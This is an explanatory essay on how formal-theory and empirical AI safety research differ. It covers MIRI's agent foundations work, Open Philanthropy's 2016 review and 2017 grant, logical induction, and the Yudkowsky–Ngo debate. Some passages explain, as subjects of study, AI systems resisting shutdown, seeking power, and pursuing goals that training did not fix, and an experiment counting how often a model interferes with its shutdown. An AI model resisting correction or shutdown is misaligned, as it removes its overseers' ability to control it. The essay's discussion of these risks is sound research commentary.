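# Formal theory and empirical engineering in AI safety research: how the two communities differ and exchange ideas

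## Two ways of working on AI safety and how each chooses its problems

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially future, more capable ones, from causing large unintended harm. Some researchers write definitions and prove theorems about reasoning machines in general, while others train models, test them and study how they work internally. The two groups read each other's papers, dispute whether the other's work has any value, and sometimes use it. Many researchers do both kinds of work, so the division is more between methods than between people.

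The systems in question are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers automatically. A programmer shows the network examples, or lets it act in some environment, and computes a score for each output. An algorithm then shifts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the network learns by acting, researchers call the score a reward. Nobody writes the resulting rule of behaviour by hand or can simply read it off the parameters afterwards. Generalisation is how the network behaves in situations that training did not include. The reward gives no direct information about this, because it is computed only for situations that came up during training.

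### One question and two weeks of work

One question in AI safety is whether a trained system will keep pursuing the goal its designers intended when it meets situations unlike its training. Suppose a simulated warehouse robot earns a reward for each parcel it brings to whichever of two doors has a green lamp over it. The lamp is over the north door throughout training, and by the end the robot delivers every parcel correctly. It may have learned to go to the lamp or to go north, since the training record is consistent with both.

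An engineer would train twenty copies of the robot from different random starting parameters, move the lamp to the south door and count how many still drive north. Suppose fourteen do. She then retrains with the lamp over the south door in 1% of the runs, then 5%, then 20%, and plots how the number of failures falls. Within a week she has a curve and an easy remedy, but she does not know whether either carries over to a system a thousand times larger that handles a company's email.

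A theorist would write S for the situations in training and D for the ones outside it. For any policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) with a perfect score on S, there is another that makes the same choices on S but picks the opposite door everywhere in D. Both earn the same reward in training, so a perfect reward implies nothing about behaviour in D. If D holds K situations with two doors each, 2^K patterns of behaviour there are compatible with perfect training, and only one of them is right every time. For K = 10, that is one pattern in 1,024.

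The theorist therefore looks for an assumption that would help, and textbook learning theory has one. Suppose new situations come from the same probability distribution as the N training situations, and training selects from a fixed list of H policies. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy with a perfect training record errs on at most (ln H + ln(1/δ))/N of the new situations. With a million policies, a thousand training situations and δ = 0.01, that is less than 2%. Such a result is called a guarantee, meaning a mathematical statement that a property holds whenever stated assumptions hold. But moving the lamp breaks the assumption about the distribution. The theorist ends Friday with a proof that reward alone cannot settle the matter and a sharper question about which of the equally good policies training tends to pick. The engineer's twenty robots are evidence on that question,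 though she may not have run them with it in mind.

### The names, and who does the work now

Formal theory is safety research that mainly produces definitions, theorems, impossibility results and mathematical models, while empirical engineering mainly produces experiments on trained models, measurements and working techniques.

Two narrower terms, agent foundations and prosaic alignment, are also common. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what an ideal or embedded reasoning agent is. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. Early topics included how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims and how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Prosaic alignment assumes that developers will build advanced AI with methods like today's machine learning, and tries to align such systems (make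 them pursue what people intend). Most prosaic work is experimental, but some is formal theory, such as theorems about how neural networks learn.

Agent foundations grew up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, but MIRI has largely left the field. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations researchers. One reader replied by asking why an organisation that wants a pause in AI development would not fund the research that the pause is supposed to make time for. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), since changing its strategy in 2024 the institute has worked to convince policymakers and the public that the world needs a halt to the development of the most capable systems. A technical governance team there writes papers on how a halt could work. The institute has money for this work,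 including a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, recorded in MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Small groups and individuals elsewhere do the mathematical work. Dovetail, a research group, aims to make powerful AI safer through foundational mathematics about AI agents, according to its mission statement, reproduced in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, had a new paper on sequence prediction in April 2026, which the forum LessWrong lists in its index of posts on *Agent foundations*.

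Empirical engineering is concentrated in the companies that build the models, especially OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the research firm Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs. It lists 10 outputs for agent foundations, 44 for sparse coding (a technique for splitting a network's internal activity into interpretable parts) and 57 for attempts to provoke bad behaviour from current models. These counts are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and one company complained that the titles in its entry did not exist. But an error of that sort would not close the gap of four or five to one between agent foundations and the other two areas. Some organisations do both kinds of work. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which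 studies how AI might cause suffering on a large scale, planned to expand both its empirical and its conceptual research in 2026.

### How each side picks its problems

Theorists tend to choose problems that would still matter for a much stronger system and that can be stated precisely. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, meets both criteria. An agent that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. This reasoning does not depend on a particular architecture, and the problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. It can also be stated mathematically as the problem of finding a goal that an agent can pursue competently while remaining indifferent to whether someone presses the off switch.

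An engineer asks what she can measure on an existing model and how soon she will know whether a change helped. To study the same topic, she would put a language model in a simulated office, have it learn that a shutdown is coming, and count how often it interferes. The approach that Arb Research lists as "pragmatic interpretability" is a pure form of this attitude. Its practitioners use lightweight tools to look inside networks and get feedback from tasks that stand in for the real problem, without waiting for a complete account of how the network works.

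Both filters let things slip. A danger with no measurable symptom yet does not make it onto the engineer's list, and a danger that resists definition does not make it onto the theorist's. Some trace of this shows in the companion website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which matches research programmes against a list of core problems. It counts 24 programmes that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that address corrigibility. (A programme may be one person or fifty, so this says little about effort.)

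People also pick problems for reasons unrelated to the problems themselves, such as their own training. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a theorist grants that an additional person would do more good by slowing AI development down, but works on agent foundations anyway because of a "comparative advantage in theorizing". No doubt many engineers likewise choose empirical work because it suits their skills.

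Where researchers publish also affects which problems they choose. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences generally want results they can compare with earlier ones, which favours experiments. Agent foundations researchers often post on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where a half-finished definition can get useful comments but a post does little for an academic career. Arb Research concede that even overviews of the field mostly capture work on problems that someone could already write a paper about.

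Computing budgets and employers probably also influence which problems researchers choose, though the size of the effect is unknown. A theorist needs little beyond a salary. An engineer who wants to study the largest models needs expensive hardware and access to the models' parameters, which the companies that own them control. A company that sells a model has strong commercial reasons to make its current model behave well, and weaker ones to study theoretical questions such as what an agent is.

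### Studying a system that does not exist yet

Theorists are interested in much stronger systems, but none exist yet to study. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, compares this to having to cure a disease before the first patient has caught it, with no samples to take and no one to test a drug on. Scientists normally earn trust by testing predictions, and engineers by building something, watching it break and fixing it. Shimi argues that neither method gives its usual assurance in alignment, because researchers can apply them only to stand-ins such as present models, toy environments and human beings. An experiment on a language model produces knowledge about that model, but applying the knowledge to a later system requires a further argument that the experiment doesn't provide. If a system is dangerous enough, researchers may also not get a second attempt.

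He argues for methodological pluralism, the view that a field should keep using several methods of inquiry, experiments included, because no single method covers all its questions. He also wants researchers to state explicitly how each method is supposed to produce knowledge. He draws his examples from theoretical computer science, whose researchers are good at learning from unpromising material.

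For example, Alex Turner and colleagues formalised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that most goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. They considered all the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among states of the world, and showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most of the shuffled versions make it optimal to seek power. Shimi sees a parallel with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimisation problems with linear constraints, which is fast in practice but takes exponentially long on its worst inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this gap by showing that the bad inputs are so isolated that a little random noise removes them. Goals without dangerous subgoals would be isolated in the same way, so a designer who missed one slightly would end up with a dangerous goal.

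The comparison also shows where Turner's argument could fail. Designers do not choose goals at random and might aim at exactly the rare region. The errors that occur in practice might also be much milder than a complete shuffle.

Another of Shimi's illustrations seems weaker. He compares Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's competence does not determine its goals, to known barriers to resolving the P versus NP question. That question, still open, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and computer scientists have proved that three families of proof technique cannot settle it on their own. On Shimi's view, the orthogonality thesis similarly shows that anyone who argues that a very capable AI will be safe because it is capable has left something out. This is a useful check, but the barriers are theorems and the thesis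 is a philosophical argument, so the comparison makes the thesis seem more certain than it is.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes what it is like to face this predicament as a theorist. Scientists look for a theory that fits a phenomenon, while mathematicians work from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, by almost wholly mathematical methods, and he is not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. He spends his days reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he has not soldered a prototype.

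He gives several reasons. Powerful agents do not exist, and building one to learn from it would be reckless. He thinks existing models do not display the phenomenon he wants to explain. Researchers also already know the underlying laws (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) but do not understand their consequences, and more data would not change that. He models his approach on computability theory, the study of what machines can compute in principle, which Alan Turing and others worked out largely by thought.

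The longest reply came from an anonymous commenter, who argued that for every mathematical model that captures a messy real system, many similar-looking ones miss the point, and only testing against data can tell them apart. People remember the elegant theories that turned out to apply and forget the rest. The commenter thought computation might be a rare case of an intuitive notion with a clean formal core. Theories of agency can already be tested on humans and on language models, which anyone can query cheaply. If a theory doesn't apply to either, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be just as untidy. The commenter added that Altair does lack data on at least one thing, namely how far real systems behave like agents at all.

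Altair replied that by "experiments" he meant running PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, which would not help with his current work. He had not meant every kind of contact with reality, and he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world. After more than three years, he does not yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so he has nothing to test, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years. Another user cited Einstein's thought experiments and information theory as examples of ideas that came from reflection. The anonymous critic answered that physicists then checked Einstein's ideas very thoroughly.

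By this stage the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that a theory of agents must eventually be tested against evidence, but they disagree about whether testing can safely wait until the theory is finished. The critic has the stronger case on this point, because Altair later says he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which fits badly with the original claim that current systems do not show the phenomenon. Altair also doesn't name a date or a result that would lead him to give up the approach.

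The historical example is also weaker than it seemed. Other commenters pointed out that Turing devised his machines to solve a problem in pure logic and turned to practical computing later, whereas Altair had described him as trying to build better computers. Turing's work is still an example of theory that came before practical computers, but not of someone setting out to develop theory for an engineering purpose and succeeding.

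The charge that the field never predicts anything is too strong. Cole Wyeth, a mathematically minded commenter, said he had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at forecasting sequences from an idealised distribution that favours simple programs. The prediction apparently held, though he calls the evidence very loose. Richard Ngo, whose earlier scepticism about simple theories of rationality the critic had quoted at length, commented that he had since changed his mind.

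The 2025 essay *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, by a researcher at PIBBSS, an organisation that brings people from other sciences into AI safety, considers the same dispute from the funders' side. It argues that safety will need more theory than it has, but that some theoretical projects are mainly a way for academics to get AI money for an existing hobby, and a few are nonsense that funders lack the background to recognise. People who have had bad experiences with such projects start to accept only what they already understand, and they reject even modest improvements to known techniques as "too much theory". Good theorists have a different failing, which the essay calls an elegance trap. After an early success, they keep generalising their one big programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas. Yet Georg Cantor and Paul Dirac also followed their sense of elegance, and others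 were slow to see the use of it.

The essay names no failed projects and gives no counts, so its evidence is the testimony of one well-placed observer. Its complaint is still believable. Mathematicians and physicists have developed, over generations, a shared sense of when to look for deeper principles and when to just calculate. AI researchers have not had time to develop one, and meanwhile, according to the essay, millions of dollars are allocated based on slogans for or against theory.

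### Dividing a field between methods

A funder could start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is the better bet for any single chemist, so every chemist, being rational, uses it. They have still not found the structure, because only model-building could reveal it. A choice that is reasonable for each researcher can therefore be bad for the community, because the hundredth person using the favoured method adds almost nothing, while the first person using the neglected method may add a good deal.

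An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose AI safety has 100 researchers. If n of them do experiments, the experiments solve the problem with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)). If m of them do theory, theory solves it with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−m/10)). The 0.6 and 0.3 are the probabilities that each method would work with unlimited staff, and the 20 and 10 set how quickly the benefit of adding researchers shrinks. Assume, as Kitcher does, that the two methods never both succeed. Then only experiments can work in 60% of possible worlds, only theory can in 30%, and neither can in the remaining 10%, so the overall probability of success is the sum of the probabilities for the two methods.

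| On experiments | On theory | Chance that experiments succeed | Chance that theory succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 67 | 33 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best split is the one where an additional person would add the same amount on either side. Solving 0.03e^(−n/20) = 0.03e^(−(100−n)/10) gives n = 66.7, or about 67 people on experiments and 33 on theory. Most of the gain comes from the first ten theorists, who raise the total by 0.19 and reduce the experiments' contribution by less than 0.003. A few theorists are worth having even if theory can contribute much less. With a ceiling of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the best split still has 18 people on theory, although the gain over having none shrinks to about 0.02.

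Kitcher also showed that the desire for personal credit can divide researchers well between methods when reason alone does not. In his model, whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone who used the winning method has an equal chance of being that person. When all 100 researchers do experiments, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, while a lone defector to theory would have nearly 3%. People keep defecting until the split reaches 67 to 33, which is exactly the best split with these numbers. This works only if the first defector can achieve something. Kitcher also considered a method that yields little until it has a critical mass of workers. In that case nobody gains by switching alone, so everyone stays put unless a whole laboratory moves at once. If theory is like that, the break-up of a team such as MIRI's is a greater loss than one would expect from the number of people on it.

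The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the two methods succeed in different worlds. If their successes are independent, the best split is about 70 to 30 and gives 0.70, compared with 0.60 for experiments alone. If theory can work only in worlds where experiments can also work, the best policy is to put everyone on experiments. The case for theory therefore depends less on how likely it is to succeed than on whether it would succeed where experiments fail, and the two communities disagree about that. The model also assumes that neither method affects the other. The warehouse robot example suggests otherwise, since an experimenter can use a theorem to decide what to count, and in that case each theorist also makes experiments more productive.

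Researchers in the model also know a great deal. To test what happens when they know less, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, placed 500 simulated scientists on a 35-by-35 grid with joined edges and let them choose between an easier and a harder project of equal worth. Scientists who could see what everyone was doing divided themselves well between the projects. When they could see only colleagues within 12 units, most took the easier project, and when they could see less than 7 units, nobody took the harder one. This result weakens the case that a field will reach the best split on its own, though the calculation of that split still holds. Funders might correct the imbalance, but the model leaves them out. *The division of cognitive labor* (2018), a later paper with the same title as Kitcher's, notes that critics have faulted such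 models for ignoring how science is funded.

Kitcher assumes in passing that everyone can recognise a correct answer once a method produces it, and for AI safety this is his most doubtful assumption. Chemists can check a proposed structure against the molecule, but nobody can yet check a proposed alignment method against the system it is meant for. A field that puts 67 people on experiments and 33 on theory might therefore accept a wrong answer from either group.

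## The 2016 review of MIRI's mathematics by machine-learning researchers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked machine-learning researchers and other computer scientists to judge a set of MIRI's mathematical results. It had to decide how much money to give MIRI, and it published its reasoning at length because it and other donors had found the institute's work so hard to assess. MIRI had worked full-time on agent foundations since 2013, outside the universities and often on problems that belong to no academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to say whether the work was good.

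### Five results and their reviewers

MIRI submitted five pieces of work from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to show what an additional employee might contribute. The selection also avoided older work that Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy advisor, might have helped to write.

One paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", is about software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so a program needs further assumptions to prove that a successor using the same logic is acceptable. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar assumed the existence of n extremely large infinite sets, which is enough for n rounds of self-checking. They built a prototype in HOL, a system for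 computer-checked proofs.

The other four concern logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one could deduce from what one already knows, given enough time. "Inductive Coherence" assigns probabilities to mathematical claims in a way that respects the logical relations between the claims. For example, two claims that exclude each other get probabilities that add to at most 1, even before anyone has settled either claim. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about learning to make good predictions even though the answers arrive later and later, as they do when the questions are about ever longer computations. "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy. The last item, logical induction, was a new result that MIRI had not yet written up.

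Each of the four papers had two readers from a group of four technical advisors: Christiano (then at UC Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI, now head of Anthropic). Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Two of them reviewed each paper, except the one on HOL, for which it was hard to find even one person with the right background. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because there was no paper to send and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, saw a presentation on it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda.

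The outside reviewers were asked to assess the soundness of the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning under limits. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces the email describing this task, written by Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation. Only the advisors assessed the work's importance for AI risk.

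### The verdict on relevance and progress

Open Philanthropy reported that the advisors generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to find. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten of those years have passed and deep learning still dominates the field, so this objection is stronger than it was in 2016.

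The reviewers found the work's progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was a clear exception, and "Optimal Predictors" got very mixed reviews. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that readers could think highly of a paper and still doubt its relevance. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper guessed that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. One of the advisors thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but wrote that "we probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue". This advisor expected future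 AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped.

"Inductive Coherence" fared worse. An outside reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, so the tenth approximation could take about 2^(2^10) steps, a number with more than 300 digits. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could compute how far a given approximation was from its final value. The reviewer added that MIRI's researchers were "smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", though he or she admitted to having only skimmed their other papers.

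An advisor objected to the same paper on safety grounds. A reasoner that satisfies the theorem will eventually exploit certain patterns, which makes it stronger but not necessarily safer. It can still be confidently wrong at any finite time, while a system that misses those patterns can be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. As an example of good research, the advisor gave Q-learning, a popular method of learning from rewards that systematically overestimates how good a situation is. Researchers identified the bias, devised a correction called double Q-learning, and found that it improved performance in modern networks. Empirical engineers count this kind of tested improvement as progress, and a theorem about behavior in the limit cannot provide it.

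The two outside reviewers of the paper on delays disagreed about basic matters. One thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The other thought that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument, and found gaps in the proof. One knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the other cited a 2013 theorem that covers them. Neither thought much of the result, but a single reviewer's opinion of such a paper is evidently unreliable.

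Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, since Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It credited MIRI with describing the AI alignment problem early and in detail, and it wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

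### MIRI's forecast and its replies

Before the reviews came in, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, sent Beckstead a forecast of how the outside reviewers would receive each paper. The table shows his probabilities next to the outcomes.

| Paper | "Good" | "Meh" | "Bad" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
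| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressive |

Soares correctly predicted the general tone of the reviews and that reviewers would accuse the paper on delays of ignoring standard simplifications. He was wrong about the HOL paper. He had written that he would be "quite surprised" by serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found enough gaps to say that the validity of the results could not be established. Soares conceded that the proof was lax, and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

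Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had rejected difficulty as a measure of merit. He wrote that the techniques that end up in a safe AI will probably have cores so simple that a reviewer thinks "Oh I could have thought of that." He took a hard-looking proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. This is a coherent view of mathematics, but it makes criticism very hard to use, because reviewers would be unimpressed by deep and shallow ideas alike.

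In his replies, Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the harsher outside review of the paper on delays. He defended a doubly exponential running time as progress, because earlier ideal methods of prediction cannot be computed at all. He thought double Q-learning was good research that the machine-learning community would do without MIRI's help. He suspected that the underlying disagreement was about two questions that checking the papers' proofs could not settle: how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

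At least one exchange was about a claim that can be checked. A reviewer asked why the paper on delays had not used a standard method that averages the forecasts of several experts, giving more weight to those with better records. Soares answered that the paper contains a counterexample in which this method fails. Questions arrive in batches of increasing size, a single coin flip fixes every answer in a batch, and the answers appear only when the batch is over. The right forecast is always 50%. But after a long batch of heads, the expert who always predicts heads has the best record, so the weighted average moves close to certainty about heads just before a new coin flip. Soares seems to be right, and the reviewer seems to have missed the point of the example. The reviewer's other complaint, that the paper's positive result needs very strong assumptions, is still valid, and Soares accepted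 it.

### What could have told the two explanations apart

The reviewers might have been unimpressed because MIRI had achieved little, or because outsiders needed much more background to see the value of its work. MIRI had said in advance that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed either way. If that is true, the reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work. For example, if reviewers are unimpressed by bad work 95% of the time and by good work 80% of the time, someone who thought the work equally likely to be good or bad should still give it a 46% chance of being good after learning that the reviewers were unimpressed. If reviewers are unimpressed by good work only 40% of the time, that chance falls to 30%.

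So it matters how often good foundational work fails to impress competent outsiders, and a funder could try to measure that. It could mix in some obscure early papers from theories that later proved fruitful, without telling the reviewers which were which. It could also have half the reviewers spend a week with the authors and see whether their opinions improved. An easier test would have been to review another MIRI paper, on how agents can learn to predict other agents like themselves. Soares had put its chance of a "good" verdict at 40% or more. MIRI submitted it, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not fit other criteria. A poor review would have counted more heavily against MIRI, since MIRI had more confidence in that paper.

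Dewey's 100 hours came closest to testing whether long exposure to MIRI's research would persuade someone of its value, and Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced afterwards. Soares blamed himself for answering Dewey's questions badly until late in the process. A sceptical commenter found that hard to accept in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser. The commenter argued that Dewey had worked with MIRI before, and that if even he could not see the value, the institute looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The same commenter thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how the papers had been selected, but bet Carl Shulman, another forum member, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of the research would not be more favourable.

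MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable in general, but argued that "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delays had led directly to logical induction, a result that no outsider had seen and that MIRI considered much more significant. Once the logical induction paper was out, other people could check at least the claim about its significance.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with a gap in probability theory, which can't represent the uncertainty of someone who knows the definition of π but hasn't calculated a particular digit. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That statement follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every provable statement of arithmetic does, so an ideal probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1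 = 2.

Their solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes proven statements. A trader is a program that places orders based on each day's prices. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Shares that the prover has not settled are counted at every value that is still logically possible. Possible gains and losses on unsettled bets therefore both count, so a trader cannot exploit the market simply by betting more and more, since its possible losses would grow too. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means roughly that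 the time needed to work out the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

For large n, no known method finds the digit of π in position 10^n quickly enough for an efficient trader. If such digits behave like random ones, about a tenth of them are 7s. If the market keeps pricing the statement that the digit is a 7 at 0.15, a trader can sell one share for each n, collecting 15 cents every time and paying out $1 whenever the digit is a 7. Over 1,000 settled bets, it takes in $150 and pays out about $100. If the price stays at 0.05, a trader that buys 1,000 shares spends $50 and collects about $100. The trader stakes only part of a fixed budget and waits for old bets to settle before placing new ones, which keeps its losses bounded. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 0.1. If a fast rule for picking out the 7s existed, a trader using it would make money at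 0.1, and the prices would have to follow the rule instead.

The same reasoning shows that the price of any single statement must eventually settle. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues sketch the proof in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Suppose a price swings between 0.3 and 0.6 forever. A trader that repeatedly buys one share at 0.3 and sells it at 0.6 gains 30 cents per swing and never risks more than its first 30 cents. Its profits grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor.

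The main theorem is that for any such theorem prover there is a computable market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner of this kind, including good calibration and justified trust in its own future beliefs. They designed the criterion to secure only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. These ten include respect for logical relations, the aim of "Inductive Coherence", and the learning of frequencies, the aim of the paper on delays. According to Soares, the simple methods for achieving each of these aims proved incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to the new result. This makes MIRI's claim about the two earlier papers believable.

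Logical induction does much less to answer the charge of irrelevance. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, it does not select which questions to compute answers to, and its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The advisor who wanted to know whether a fixed system is behaving reasonably today would have the same complaint about logical induction.

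### The renewal of 2017

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017 with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had turned down a year earlier. It gave two main reasons. First, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

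The sceptic on the forum lost his bet, and Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI. The new review supports MIRI's account, since MIRI's best result impressed a strong outsider once it was written up. It also suggests that the 2016 review rated MIRI's progress too low, because no outsider had reviewed the strongest of the five items. But it was one person's opinion, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make such a grant to any lab on that basis alone. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical of the research's value. It now thought there was a better case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, which can justify a speculative grant but falls well short of agreement with MIRI.

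### MIRI after the grants

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI describes agent foundations as its focus from 2013, followed in 2017–2020 by a new, "engineering-heavy" set of alignment research directions. So for most of the period of the larger grant, MIRI's main work was not the mathematics that had helped it win the grant. It turned to policy in 2024, after several more years of reorienting.

The theorists left MIRI in the same year. A reader commenting on MIRI's newsletter asked how Scott Garrabrant, lead author on the logical induction paper, and his colleague Abram Demski were "going to eat".

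In a discussion of the fundraiser by MIRI (2025), an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. This was a personal opinion, and an employee is hardly neutral. The claim is also about the team's influence on how people talk about agents, whereas the 2016 advisors had asked whether the work would make real systems safer.

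In 2016 Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and very little hands-on experience of machine learning. In June 2026 MIRI announced six papers, all from its technical governance team, for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings.

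## The dispute over what experiments on present models can show

The 2016 review left open how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. From September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length on the chat platform Discord with researchers who were more hopeful than he was, and MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited. Richard Ngo was the first to question him, and Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, joined later. They discussed whether anyone can learn from work on weaker systems how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

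### The theorists' argument

Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any single reply as his main argument, because he had tailored them to Ngo's questions. But an argument with four premises recurs in his replies, in the summary from *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), and in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers.

1. An AI that can change the course of the world must be good at finding plans that work, which includes foreseeing obstacles and getting round them.
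2. Training selects systems whose plans succeed, but it does not settle which goals those plans serve outside training.
3. Some methods that control weak systems stop working on much more capable ones, and some of these failures give no earlier sign.
4. A failure at the dangerous level may be fatal, so nobody can correct it and try again.

The conclusion is that success on present models is weak evidence that a method will work when it matters most.

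Ngo used language models to argue against the first premise. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, could do a range of reasoning tasks but was not very "agentic", meaning that it hardly pursued goals. He suggested that an AI might therefore become a superb mathematician, or even help with alignment research, without pursuing anything in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that training a system in one ability also gives it related ones. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also have the basic ability to drive blue ones, and he thought that proving theorems draws on the same deep skills as making tools and manipulating people. He allowed that a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns, but he did not think alignment research could be done that way.

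Shah agreed that high-impact plans need the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky described. The premise has since gained some support, because developers have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks on computers. However, developers deliberately trained the models for such tasks, so this does not show that goal-directed planning develops with intelligence even when no one trains for it.

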